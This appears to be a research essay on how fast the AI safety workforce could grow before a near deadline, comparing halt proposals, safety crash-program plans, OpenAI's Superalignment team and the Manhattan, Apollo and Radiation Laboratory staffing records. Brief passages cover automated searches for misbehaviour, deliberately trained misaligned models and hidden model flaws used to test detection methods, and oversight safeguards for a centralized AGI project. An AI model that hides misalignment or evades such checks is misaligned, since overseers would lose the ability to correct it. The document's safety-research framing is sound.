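In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe how MIRI's halt might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips, bans training runs above a set size and forbids research that would lead toward superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. Because nobody knows how hard the problems are, they want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades. They accept that the political will for an agreement does not exist yet.

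If the field follows trend growth to about 1,390 people by the end of 2029 and then stays that size, a 3.4-year halt would add as many researcher-years as the whole crash program in the running example. It would also allow time for work that has to be done in sequence, which hiring does not. But a halt that long would need wide cooperation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A six-month halt would add only about 700 researcher-years.

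A halt would not remove the need for researchers either. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending one include a strong alignment field that has solved problems for years. People trained before a halt could help build that field and work throughout the halt. If governments never agree to a halt, those people would still be available for the attempt that MIRI expects to fail. A planner who thinks a halt might happen therefore has a reason to train people now, even with the deadline close.

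Others accept part of MIRI's program. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly supports building an "off switch", the means to shut down the most advanced projects if governments decide to, but disagrees somewhat with a long halt. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends limited pauses by single companies, during which staff would move to alignment and product work.

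### What people in the field would fund

The people who lead AI safety organizations do not rank technical research first. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers on AI safety and other risks to humanity's survival. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers use it. This includes manual work, which led some respondents to give later dates. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of it arriving by 2033, and the 48 people who answered an optional question gave a median of 2030 for a 25% chance. Only 22% gave at least a 50% chance of it arriving by 2030. A program built for a deadline before 2030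 would therefore prepare for an arrival that most respondents thought less likely than not.

Respondents also rated whether each risk should get more or fewer resources, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The risk that people use AI to seize power scored highest, with an average of +0.78. The risk that misaligned AI takes over averaged −0.14. People who expected general AI by 2032 leaned toward more resources for the misalignment risk, while those who expected it later leaned clearly toward fewer. This gives some support to the idea that people with short timelines see safety work as more urgent.

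When 58 respondents chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and US-China relations ranked highest.

This seems to conflict with the agreement at the same summit that talent was the main constraint. The two are consistent if the missing people are mostly advocates, managers and founders of organizations. One respondent wanted recruitment to target experienced people who could start and lead organizations, and complained that most safety fellowships act as internships for the AI companies.

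The ranking is weak evidence against hiring researchers, because the question was about where to add resources and technical research already gets more than most of the alternatives. A reader also pointed out that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, while others assumed that every area could grow. The reader guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of the thinking on AI safety, and noted that some had read memos urging more work on human power grabs before they answered. The organizers replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

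In a smaller exercise in November 2026, *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were ready to publish. They reported that they had convinced each other on many points and that their positions had "converged a lot", which had not happened in an earlier debate between them.

Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a satirical summary by an AI system, reports that cousin_it thought activism to slow AI down was undervalued and that some money should move toward it. Herd thought the answer depended on the particular project, and offered a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own estimates. By the summary's account, they ended up recommending both kinds of work, along with better models for choosing between them.

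According to Barlark, the exchange also includes a warning that some alignment work could do harm by hiding signs of misalignment, because companies and governments would then see fewer of the failures that might frighten them into caution. But holding back useful work so that those failures happen is also risky, because it leaves that work to the last minute.

Herd's first priority was to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. If they do, a crash program can put thousands of people to work on current models, and their results should carry over. If they don't, most of those people would be improving methods that fail on superhuman systems, and the money would do more good spent on theory or on securing a delay.

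## Reading the proposals for a Manhattan or Apollo project for AI safety

Thousands more safety researchers would need employers, funding and AI models to work on. Several writers have proposed crash programs that would supply some of this, and most compare their plans to the Manhattan Project. Other people use the same name for plans to build very powerful AI before a rival does.

### Projects to build advanced AI first

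In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress, called for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The commission meant systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. According to MeriTalk, it wanted the Pentagon to give AI programs its "DX" rating, which gives them top priority for resources, and wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts. Anna Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategy.

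Officials soon adopted the comparison. Rebecca Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which his department promised that the United States would win.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how to set up and secure such a project, drawing on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers and data center designers. It credits a June 2024 manifesto by Leopold Aschenbrenner with making the idea popular. Aschenbrenner had complained a year earlier that almost nobody was working on alignment.

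A project like this would mostly hire capabilities researchers, so its staff should not count toward a safety target. It would compete with safety organizations for some of the same people, and it could bring the deadline closer. A reader can tell the two kinds of project apart by asking what each would deliver if it succeeded. Some proposals would deliver both safety methods and a more powerful AI.

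### What the safety proposals specify

Samuel Hammond's plan is the most detailed. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he gave the project five functions:

1. Bring the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules.
2. Build government-owned data centers with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks.
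3. Compel the companies to collaborate on alignment, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities.
4. Let academics and other outside scientists study the insides of large models.
5. Run a cloud platform on which the government can train models for its own use.

Officials at the Department of Energy or NIST, the federal standards agency, would oversee a joint venture with the companies. Work with existing models could continue unchanged. Companies building somewhat stronger models would have to disclose their plans and accept audits, and only government data centers could host the largest training runs.

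Hammond gives no staff number, but he describes much of the data-center program as a jobs program for interpretability, which was labor-intensive and short of computing power. He wants existing alignment organizations to help set the priorities or even run the project. His budget is "several billion dollars". At the $300,000 per researcher-year used earlier, each billion would pay for about 3,300 researcher-years, but Hammond wants the money mainly for training runs. He thinks the government should build models far more powerful than companies can afford, so that researchers see dangerous abilities years before such models become commercial. His safety project would therefore also advance capabilities. He accepts that risk because, if alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, the project might at least produce solid evidence for shutting everything down.

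In the same month, May 2023, a sociologist writing in Salon proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would work only on safety. Governments would fund it internationally, and it could be a single air-gapped facility, a set of large grants to university labs, or prizes of up to a billion dollars for a complete solution to alignment. These options need very different numbers of people. A facility must hire its whole staff, while grants mostly buy the time of people who already have university jobs. A prize requires no staff except judges who can recognize a solution.

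The largest workforce appears in a proposal to the Future Fund, a grantmaker that closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Corlouer's *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposed an institute with hundreds to thousands of full-time researchers and engineers and as much computing power as the leading AI companies. The institute would pay enough to attract top capabilities researchers, which would also slow their former employers, and would offer students stipends comparable to a doctoral program or an entry-level industry job. One reader liked the idea but thought the Manhattan name was too closely tied to offensive weapons.

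In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Greg Colbourn (2023) proposed that a panel of leading alignment researchers name a small dream team. Each member would be offered about $5 million to work on alignment for a year, starting with a two-week retreat. The same money would pay nearly 17 ordinary researchers for a year, so each fellow would have to accomplish as much as that group to justify the expense. Hiring the 4,800 extra people in the running example on these terms would cost $24 billion a year, which is Hammond's figure for the whole Manhattan Project in today's money.

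Colbourn quotes an objection to the idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people who excelled in fields with quick, clear feedback would do equally well without it. Yudkowsky also thinks that neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. Colbourn wanted to test this by making some offers. There is a little evidence on each side. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI to work on alignment after readers of his blog asked what it would take and Jan Leike made him a serious offer. The Chinese company Huawei has hired four winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, but they all kept working close to their earlier research. Colbourn approached people and organizations privately and found nobody willing to run the program. By the time he published the plan, he thought a global moratorium on AI development was more urgent.

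*Manhattan project for aligned AI* sketches what might happen if leading scientists took the danger seriously only months or a few years before the deadline. Dozens of them, with many assistants, would join a project to build safe general AI. The piece expresses doubt that even 40 highly motivated top scientists could solve the problem in a few years, starting from present knowledge. Large salaries would not help much either, because the scientists would not yet agree on what the problem was. The piece therefore calls for researchers to use the time before such a project to make the danger clearer and narrow down the possible approaches.

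| Proposal | Budget | Staff | Employer | Compute | Secrecy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Several billion dollars | None named | Companies and government in a joint venture | Government data centers | Air gap, some sites top secret | None named |
| San Francisco Project | No total; a prize of up to $1 billion | None named | Depends on the form | Named only for the single facility | Air gap for the single facility | Before general AI, no date |
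| Corlouer | None named | Hundreds to thousands | The institute | Equal to the leading companies | None named | None named |
| Colbourn | About $5 million per person | None named | A fellowship with university ties | None named | None named | None; one-year terms |
| *Manhattan project for aligned AI* | Tens or hundreds of billions of dollars | Dozens of top scientists, many assistants | None named | None named | None named | Months to a few years |

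Only the late-start sketch has a budget, a staff size and a deadline, and all three are rough. If it had $50 billion and 40 leading scientists, that would be more than $1 billion per scientist, so most of the money would presumably go to computing. Corlouer's range is wide enough to include the 6,200 people in the running example. But none of the five plans derives its staff size from a list of problems, so none shows that 6,200 is the right number.

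More recent calls for action put less emphasis on hiring researchers. Craig Scott's *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (December 2026) repeats a call he made at a summit in Ottawa for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He links this response to efforts to slow the release of unsafe models, which would allow more time for regulation and for AI that is safe by design.

In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes what amounts to a very short crash program, a fallback if the world fails to agree on a pause. The leading companies that care about alignment would stop advancing just before superintelligence and spend their lead over the next company, two or six months in Alexander's examples, on alignment research. Olson's tally implies about 170 safety staff at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, who could do 85 researcher-years of work in six months. Even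 if the companies tripled their teams beforehand, most of the work would have to come from the very advanced AI systems that Alexander expects them to have by then.

### What OpenAI and the British government tried

OpenAI's Superalignment team came closest to testing these ideas. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike set out to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

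The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use enormous amounts of computing power to expand the effort, so the plan did not depend on a large human workforce. People would train this system, using other AI systems to help judge its work. They would then search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in its internals. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that their methods could detect these models.

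OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Jeremy Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and all of them said it never received anything close to the promised share. Managers also routinely refused its requests for extra computing power between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

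According to one of these people, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the computing every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever stopped working with the team, which lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. But one source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

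The team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But 25 people working for ten months do only about 21 researcher-years of work, and without the promised computing they could not pursue their larger ideas. The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether four years would have been enough. It more strongly supports the view that a budget promise needs a unit of measurement, a schedule and someone with the power to enforce it. After the team ended, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would rely more on testing the models it was building.

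The UK AI Security Institute took a different approach with its Alignment Project, which pays researchers at other institutions. The project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. This was a substantial addition to the field, since the largest philanthropic funder had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The project's funding later rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million ($7.5 million) from OpenAI.

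The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. One grant went to economists who study how rules and incentives shape behavior, and another to Stanford researchers who want to make the results of AI training more predictable. Both teams could start without leaving their universities.

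The response suggests that many researchers in other fields would do alignment work if someone paid for it, though the institute has not published how many of the rejected proposals were good. The project is also tiny compared with a crash program. £27 million is about $36 million at OpenAI's exchange rate, which would pay for 120 researcher-years at $300,000 each. The running example adds about 4,700 researcher-years to what the field would do anyway.

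The institute told applicants in *Our priority research areas* to expect a new round in summer 2026. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who want to change fields and universities deciding whether to hire them need more certainty than that.

### What would count as finished

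A commenter on *Manhattan project for aligned AI* explains that in 1942 the main unknowns for the builders of the atomic bomb were how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how fast factories could separate it from ordinary uranium. Dividing the amount by the rate gave the time required. Early estimates of the amount differed by a factor of ten, which implied anything from one year to ten. Better measurements brought this down to about three. The commenter adds that the theory was solid enough for the United States to use the uranium bomb without testing it first.

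The Apollo program also had a clear goal, to land people on the Moon and bring them back, and engineers already understood the laws of motion and gravity. AI safety planners can't do a calculation like the bomb builders' because nobody knows how much work remains.

The National Interest (2025) argued that the three-year Manhattan Project drew on decades of basic science and open exchange among allies. If alignment still needs that kind of groundwork, today's field should be compared with physics well before 1942.

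Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) objects to comparisons with the atomic bomb and the moon landing because AI has no clear endpoint. Lawfare likewise criticizes talk of a race for implying a finish line. Both pieces concern national AI policy, but safety research also lacks a clear endpoint, because companies keep building new models and a method that works on one generation may fail on the next.

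In a footnote to its Superalignment announcement, OpenAI said that solving the problem would include giving the machine-learning and safety communities enough evidence to convince them that it was solved. If the team was not very confident by the end, it hoped that its findings would help others plan. The definition sensibly leaves the verdict to outsiders, but they could all be convinced by a solution that doesn't work. They also disagree about what evidence would be enough. MIRI's leaders, for example, would probably reject results that satisfied most researchers at the AI companies.

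A more practical target is a safety case for one AI system. A program with a 2029 deadline could name the system, list in advance the claims its researchers must support, and pay an independent team to look for flaws. The reviewers' approval would complete the work for that system only. Researchers would have to make a new case for its successor, so the program would need a permanent staff as well as a surge of temporary researchers.

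The goal also has to be written down before the work starts. Readers of the late-start sketch disagreed about whether the Manhattan Project had succeeded. One called it a failure because the war in Europe ended before the bomb was ready. Another thought the aim was to get the bomb before an Axis power did, which the project clearly achieved.

### The nuclear comparison and the danger of a race

Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. She argues that three parts of the comparison need more scrutiny: who controls the technology, how nuclear safety relates to AI safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. She does find one useful parallel. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But the harm from a model comes later, through people who misuse it, and nuclear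 weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

Her point about release matters for a crash program in AI safety, which would have to persuade or compel private companies to use its methods in products it does not control, whereas the army kept control of the bombs it built.

The main reply is that an analogy can be useful even if it fits poorly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and concludes that such comparisons can inform policy despite large differences between the technologies. Hammond also calls the analogy imperfect, but he uses it because the Manhattan Project tried to master a dangerous technology and he wants an alternative to pausing AI research. On this evidence, nuclear history may help a planner design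 inspections or decide who has authority over a project, but it helps little in estimating how many researchers alignment needs.

Critics also worry that a state project would turn into a race, even if it began as a safety effort. In March 2025, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that a Manhattan Project approach to the AI arms race could backfire (Beatrice Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions behind a race also make it unwise. If superintelligence would give one country overwhelming power, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it finished. Cooperation would then be better for everyone. A commenter doubted the premise that nobody could keep such a project secret, and suggested that a few hundred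 brilliant people with a few thousand chips might manage it. If so, an agreement would be harder to verify.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the US government could keep a single AGI project from becoming an uncontrolled race, but takes no position on whether the government should run one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to block new training runs. Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Technical teams would report on dangerous abilities every quarter, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a listed ability appeared. The project would keep reassessing how hard alignment is, and its leaders would have to be willing to give up on building general AI quickly.

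For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system like CRITIC, which US intelligence agencies began using in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster warnings would help only if leaders were willing to act on them. Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the objections of atomic scientists, and that the threat of a German bomb had largely faded while their work continued. Hastings-Woodhouse would give dissenters anonymity, legal protection and a formal way to settle their complaints. These protections are better than relying on goodwill, but a government convinced it was losing a race could still overrule the board or change the law.

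A simpler protection is for the safety project not to train frontier models. The university grants in the San Francisco Project and the awards from the Alignment Project carry much less risk of starting a race than Hammond's data centers. But researchers would then depend on companies for access to the strongest models, and OpenAI has said that work requiring such models and a lot of computing is often difficult for independent researchers. People who think safety research has to happen on the most powerful systems will therefore accept more risk of a race than people who think theory and smaller models are enough. A project could reduce this conflict by getting a legal right to study companies' models instead of building its own.

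### Questions to ask about any proposal

**What will the people do?** "Alignment research" is too vague an answer for a budget of billions. A proposal for 6,200 people should divide them among specific problems. It should also say which work can start at once, which has to wait for earlier results, and how much computing each part needs. Hammond's interpretability program is more specific than most of these plans, but he does not say what the researchers should have learned by the end. A proposal should also count people who build more capable models separately from those who work on safety, or its headcount will be misleading.

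**Who will supervise the new researchers?** In the running example, about 5,400 newcomers join the field, nearly seven for each researcher there at the start, and many of those researchers could not direct a team. A small elite group would also need experts to judge its work. Yudkowsky complained that funders could not evaluate the work unless he supervised them closely, and he said he lacked the stamina for that. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each research agenda its own team and let teams merge if one approach looked especially promising. A planner using that model can count the people able to lead such teams, and should hire only as many researchers as they can supervise.

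**How will anyone recognize success?** The proposal should name the judges, the evidence they will accept, the date of their decision and what happens if they say no. OpenAI's footnote comes closest to doing this, but it doesn't name the judges or give them the power to stop the company from going ahead.

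## Checking a plan against past crash programs

The fair comparison for a target of 6,200 safety researchers is with the scientists and engineers in past crash programs. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had far more people at their peaks, about 125,000 and 400,000, but most of them built factories, ran machines or made parts. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a wartime project, is closer to what safety research would need.

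### How many of the people were researchers

The US Army set up the organization that ran the Manhattan Project in August 1942. Staff numbers peaked 22 months later, in June 1944, at 125,310, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Spending also peaked in 1944. It rose from $16 million in 1942 to $345 million in 1943 and $939 million in 1944, then fell to $610 million in 1945, according to a table from a history of the project that a reader posted under the article.

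Most of the workforce built or operated the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the material for the bombs. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, had at most a couple of thousand people in these figures, or under 2% of the total. The research share was somewhat higher, because about 1,800 technically trained soldiers also worked at Los Alamos by August 1945 and other scientists worked in university laboratories. But more than 90% of the money went to building factories and producing bomb material.

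The project also had to hire many more people than it employed at its peak. Wellerstein found about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, nearly five for every job at the peak. At Hanford, an average of 20% of construction workers left every month. Researchers leave much less often, but a safety program would still have to replace some. If a tenth of the people in the field at the start of each year left during that year, the running example would need about 550 recruits on top of its 5,400.

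The Radiation Laboratory opened in late 1940 to develop microwave radar. It grew from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people by late 1945, according to the American Institute of Physics. At the peak in August 1945, 1,189 of the staff, or 31%, were scientists and engineers. The rest included technicians, draftsmen, mechanics and secretaries. The share of scientists and engineers is much higher than the Manhattan Project's, partly because the count excludes workers at the outside manufacturers that built most of the radar sets.

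For Apollo, NASA's historical data book (NASA, 2023) gives yearly figures that include contractors. They cover the whole agency, as of June each year.

| Year | Total workforce | Contractors' share | Scientists and engineers | Their growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 46,700 | 78% | 10,800 | – |
| 1961 | 75,000 | 77% | 18,400 | 70% |
| 1962 | 139,200 | 83% | 33,200 | 80% |
| 1963 | 248,300 | 88% | 59,200 | 78% |
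| 1964 | 379,600 | 91% | 81,200 | 37% |
| 1965 | 411,000 | 92% | 86,100 | 6% |
| 1966 | 396,000 | 91% | 91,700 | 7% |
| 1967 | 309,100 | 88% | 79,300 | −14% |
| 1968 | 246,200 | 86% | 65,100 | −18% |

Scientists and engineers made up between 21% and 26% of the workforce throughout. Their number peaked at 91,700 in 1966, when about 63,000 of them worked on human spaceflight, which included Apollo and the smaller Gemini program. Most were engineers at private companies, and NASA itself employed only 14,300 of the 91,700.

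### Growth compared with the running example

In the running example, the number of safety researchers must grow 99% a year for three years. The number of scientists and engineers working for NASA, including those at contractors, grew 76% a year from 1960 to 1963. It never doubled in a single year, even though the president had set a deadline for reaching the Moon and NASA's budget grew tenfold between 1960 and 1965.

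The number of contractors' scientists and engineers working on NASA contracts grew by 98% in the year to June 1962 and by 93% in the next. This is the best precedent for the growth in the running example, but part of it came from companies moving engineers they already employed off military work. NASA's own scientists and engineers increased by only 41% and 34% in the same two years.

A single organization can grow faster than that. *Personnel Growth*, an appendix to a history of Project Mercury, the first American program to put people in space, covers the group that became the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston. The group had 35 scientists and engineers among 45 staff in October 1958, and 1,514 among 3,345 in June 1963. In 1962 alone, the number of scientists and engineers rose from 470 to 1,254. The center could draw on the rest of a much larger agency. It also needed proportionally more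 support staff as it grew, and the share of scientists and engineers fell from 78% to 45%. A safety program that budgets only for researchers would probably leave out many of the people it needs.

The number of scientists and engineers at the Radiation Laboratory grew about 120% a year on average, faster than the running example requires. But the laboratory started with 30 people, and it grew fastest when it had fewer scientists and engineers than there are AI safety researchers now, about 790. After reaching that size, it added only another 400.

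Percentages also overstate how hard it would be to recruit enough people in the running example. NASA and its contractors added 48,400 scientists and engineers in three years, about nine times as many people as the safety program would. A rich country can clearly move that many technical people into a new project. It is less clear whether a field of 790 can take in 5,400 newcomers, since NASA and its contractors started with 10,800 scientists and engineers.

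### Where the scientists came from

None of the three projects had to train most of its scientists from scratch. The Radiation Laboratory looked for physicists who had built particle accelerators, because they already understood high-frequency equipment. Ernest Lawrence, who ran an accelerator laboratory at Berkeley, used his contacts to recruit them. A nuclear physics conference brought about 600 scientists to Boston in October 1940, and the Radiation Laboratory's organizers briefed some two dozen recruits there over lunch. Isidor Rabi came from Columbia with his students Jerrold Zacharias and Norman Ramsey, so the three were already used to working together. By 1945 the laboratory had staff from 69 academic institutions.

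The recruits also had specific things to build. Britain had given the United States a cavity magnetron, a device that produced far more microwave power than anything the Americans had. The laboratory's first assignments were a radar for night fighters, a navigation system for bombers and a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns. Its first test radar picked up echoes from the Boston skyline on 4 January 1941, less than two months after the first staff meeting.

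The Manhattan Project got its scientists mainly through contracts with universities and companies, or because their employers released them. Its administrators had unusual powers to recruit and keep other staff, according to the personnel history of the Manhattan District, the army organization in charge. That history leaves out Los Alamos. Government employment offices sent job applicants to the project before offering them anything else. When machinists and toolmakers were scarce, the War Manpower Commission forced other companies to release them, even from urgent war work. Workers who left while the project still needed them could be shut out of other jobs for 60 days.

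The army was another source of staff. By the time the first bomb fell on Japan, the Manhattan District had individually picked more than 3,600 scientific and technical men for its military unit. It also arranged draft deferments for young scientists. In spring 1944 the Selective Service director for Massachusetts demanded 50 of the Radiation Laboratory's men for the draft, and MIT's president complained that morale had hit a record low. The laboratory kept the men after senior officials intervened.

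NASA built its early staff by absorbing whole organizations. It opened in October 1958 with nearly 8,000 people from an older aeronautics agency, according to Kraemer's *Organizing for Exploration*. In 1960 it took over the army's rocket team in Huntsville, Alabama, which added 4,256 people according to NASA's data book, or 5,367 according to Kraemer. On either figure, the transfer accounted for most of the 57% increase in NASA's own staff in the second half of 1960. The absorbed organizations also brought managers, equipment and working habits. A little over 80% of NASA's scientists and engineers in the 1960s and 1970s had a background in these organizations.

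The country also had a large supply of engineers outside NASA. Kraemer credits the GI Bill and a similar law after the Korean War, which paid for veterans' education, as well as military training programs at universities and draft exemptions for engineering students and government engineers. Industry had most of the country's experience with missiles and fast aircraft, which is one reason NASA contracted so much of the work to it.

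### When money arrives before people

Scientists can ask for more money when they are scarce. In the Manhattan Project, researchers probably got the largest raises. They often asked for more than the Manhattan District thought justified, and it paid because it could not do without them. According to a government review in the early 1960s, contractors were competing so hard for talent that federal laboratories were losing their competence. Government contracts funded this competition.

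Most research spending is pay, and the number of trained researchers changes slowly, so some of any new funding only raises the pay of existing researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, examined scientists' wages in the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey. He found that federal research spending raised wages significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much such spending achieves may therefore be 30 to 50% too high.

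*Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of Goolsbee's work, reports that aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained when defense spending rose, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, did not. This difference makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising for some unrelated reason.

If a planner's estimate were too high by the same proportion, the $1.4 billion in the running example would buy 3,100 to 3,600 additional researcher-years instead of 4,700. This range is only an illustration, because Goolsbee studied a government that funded a large part of all US research. A safety program would be small next to the AI companies, so it would have to match their pay but would hardly raise pay across the industry.

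Supervisors, however, are scarce, and every new team needs one. If competition for experienced people raised the annual cost of each of the 790 current researchers by half, from $300,000 to $450,000, the increase would cost about $356 million over three years. That is a quarter of the program's budget, and it would add no researchers.

Later evidence is more encouraging. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied industries across the rich countries of the OECD and companies in France, using changes in defense spending to separate cause from effect. They found that a 10% increase in public spending on defense research raised private research spending by 4.3%, according to ITIF (2019), a technology-policy think tank. In a summary quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, they write that wage and employment data pointed to growth in research jobs, not just higher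 labor costs.

Both results can be right. Moretti and colleagues compared private research with government funding from earlier years, so companies had time to hire. A three-year program has much less time, so Goolsbee's result is the safer basis for its budget, at least for the most experienced people.

Funding can also stop growing before the people it attracted find permanent jobs. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US biomedical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen drew on this episode in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* After 2003 the budget barely grew, and inflation reduced what it could buy. But universities had expanded their laboratories and trained more young scientists, who were now applying for their own grants. The share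 of grant applications that succeeded fell from about 30% during the doubling to about 20% by 2006.

The NIH doubling took five years, with growth averaging 15% a year, slower than AI safety's trend growth. The running example doubles the field every year, so a sudden stop would be much harsher. Employing 6,200 people through 2030 would cost about $1.9 billion at $300,000 each, more than the three-year expansion would. A funder who has promised money only until the deadline would be asking people to change careers for a job that might last a few months.

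The Radiation Laboratory was easier to close. According to its successor, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it shut down on the last day of 1945, and most of its staff returned to academia. Many had been on leave from universities that still had a place for them. A safety program could copy this by borrowing researchers for a fixed term and paying their employers to hold their jobs open.

### Why new students come too late

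Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958, eleven months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Among other things, the act offered loans to college students and created graduate fellowships that lasted up to three years. It provided for 1,000 fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three.

A student who started college with one of the loans in the fall of 1959 would normally have graduated in the summer of 1963. By then NASA and its contractors had 59,200 scientists and engineers, more than five times as many as in 1960. If the same student then spent five years on a doctorate, they would have finished in 1968, when NASA and its contractors were cutting jobs and had 29% fewer scientists and engineers than in 1966. The fellowships worked faster because they went to people who already had a degree, but even a three-year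 fellowship that began in 1959 ran until 1962.

Some of these students did useful research before they finished, so measuring the delay by the date of their degrees overstates it. The act may have been a very good investment for the decades after Apollo. But it could not have supplied most of the people for Apollo's growth, who were engineers that earlier policies had helped to train.

Romer argues in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that US policy has often made the opposite mistake, subsidizing companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would produce them. A planner for AI safety has to divide spending between research jobs and training. If the deadline is the end of 2029, someone who starts a five-year doctorate in the fall of 2027 will finish almost three years late. Funding new doctoral students is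 therefore a way to prepare in case the deadline turns out to be later, and a plan for 2029 should count only the research they can do as students.

### How far these conditions hold for AI safety

The supply of existing skills is the most favorable condition. Much of today's safety research uses the same programming and machine-learning methods as other AI work, and far more people know those methods than work on safety. A program would not have to teach most of them to train or test a model, though that doesn't show how well they would do after changing fields. It is less clear that anyone has the skills for the theoretical work, where researchers are still looking for the right concepts.

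In 1943 the Manhattan Project could take a toolmaker from another employer. No government now directs AI researchers to safety work, so a safety program in 2027 would have to outbid some of the richest companies in the world for them. The only priority rating raised in the US debate, the Pentagon's "DX" rating, was meant to speed up AI programs in general. Without the power to take workers from other employers, a safety program should expect to hire more slowly than the wartime projects or pay much more.

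Only the AI companies can move whole teams on a large scale. They could reassign capabilities researchers together with their managers and computers, much as NASA's contractors moved engineers from missiles to spacecraft. The four companies in Olson's tally had just over 11,000 employees. If they moved one in ten to safety, the field would gain about 1,100 people, less than a quarter of the roughly 4,800 that the running example needs beyond trend growth. Many employees work in sales or administration, so moving even one in ten would take a large share of the technical staff.

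A clear goal is the condition that AI safety most obviously lacks. The Radiation Laboratory knew within weeks whether its first radar worked, but no comparable test can show that a superhuman system is safe. Some parts of the problem have clear tests, such as finding a flaw that another team has deliberately hidden in a model. The past projects are better evidence that work on those parts could grow quickly than that the whole field could.

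Anyone who still uses Apollo as a model should at least use its growth rate of 76% a year. At that rate, the field would have about 4,300 researchers at the end of 2029 instead of 6,200, and would do about a fifth less work before the deadline than in the running example. Even that rate is optimistic for a program that relies on ordinary hiring, because NASA began with thousands of experienced engineers and could contract with companies that already employed many more.

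## Estimating how many newcomers can be trained and hired

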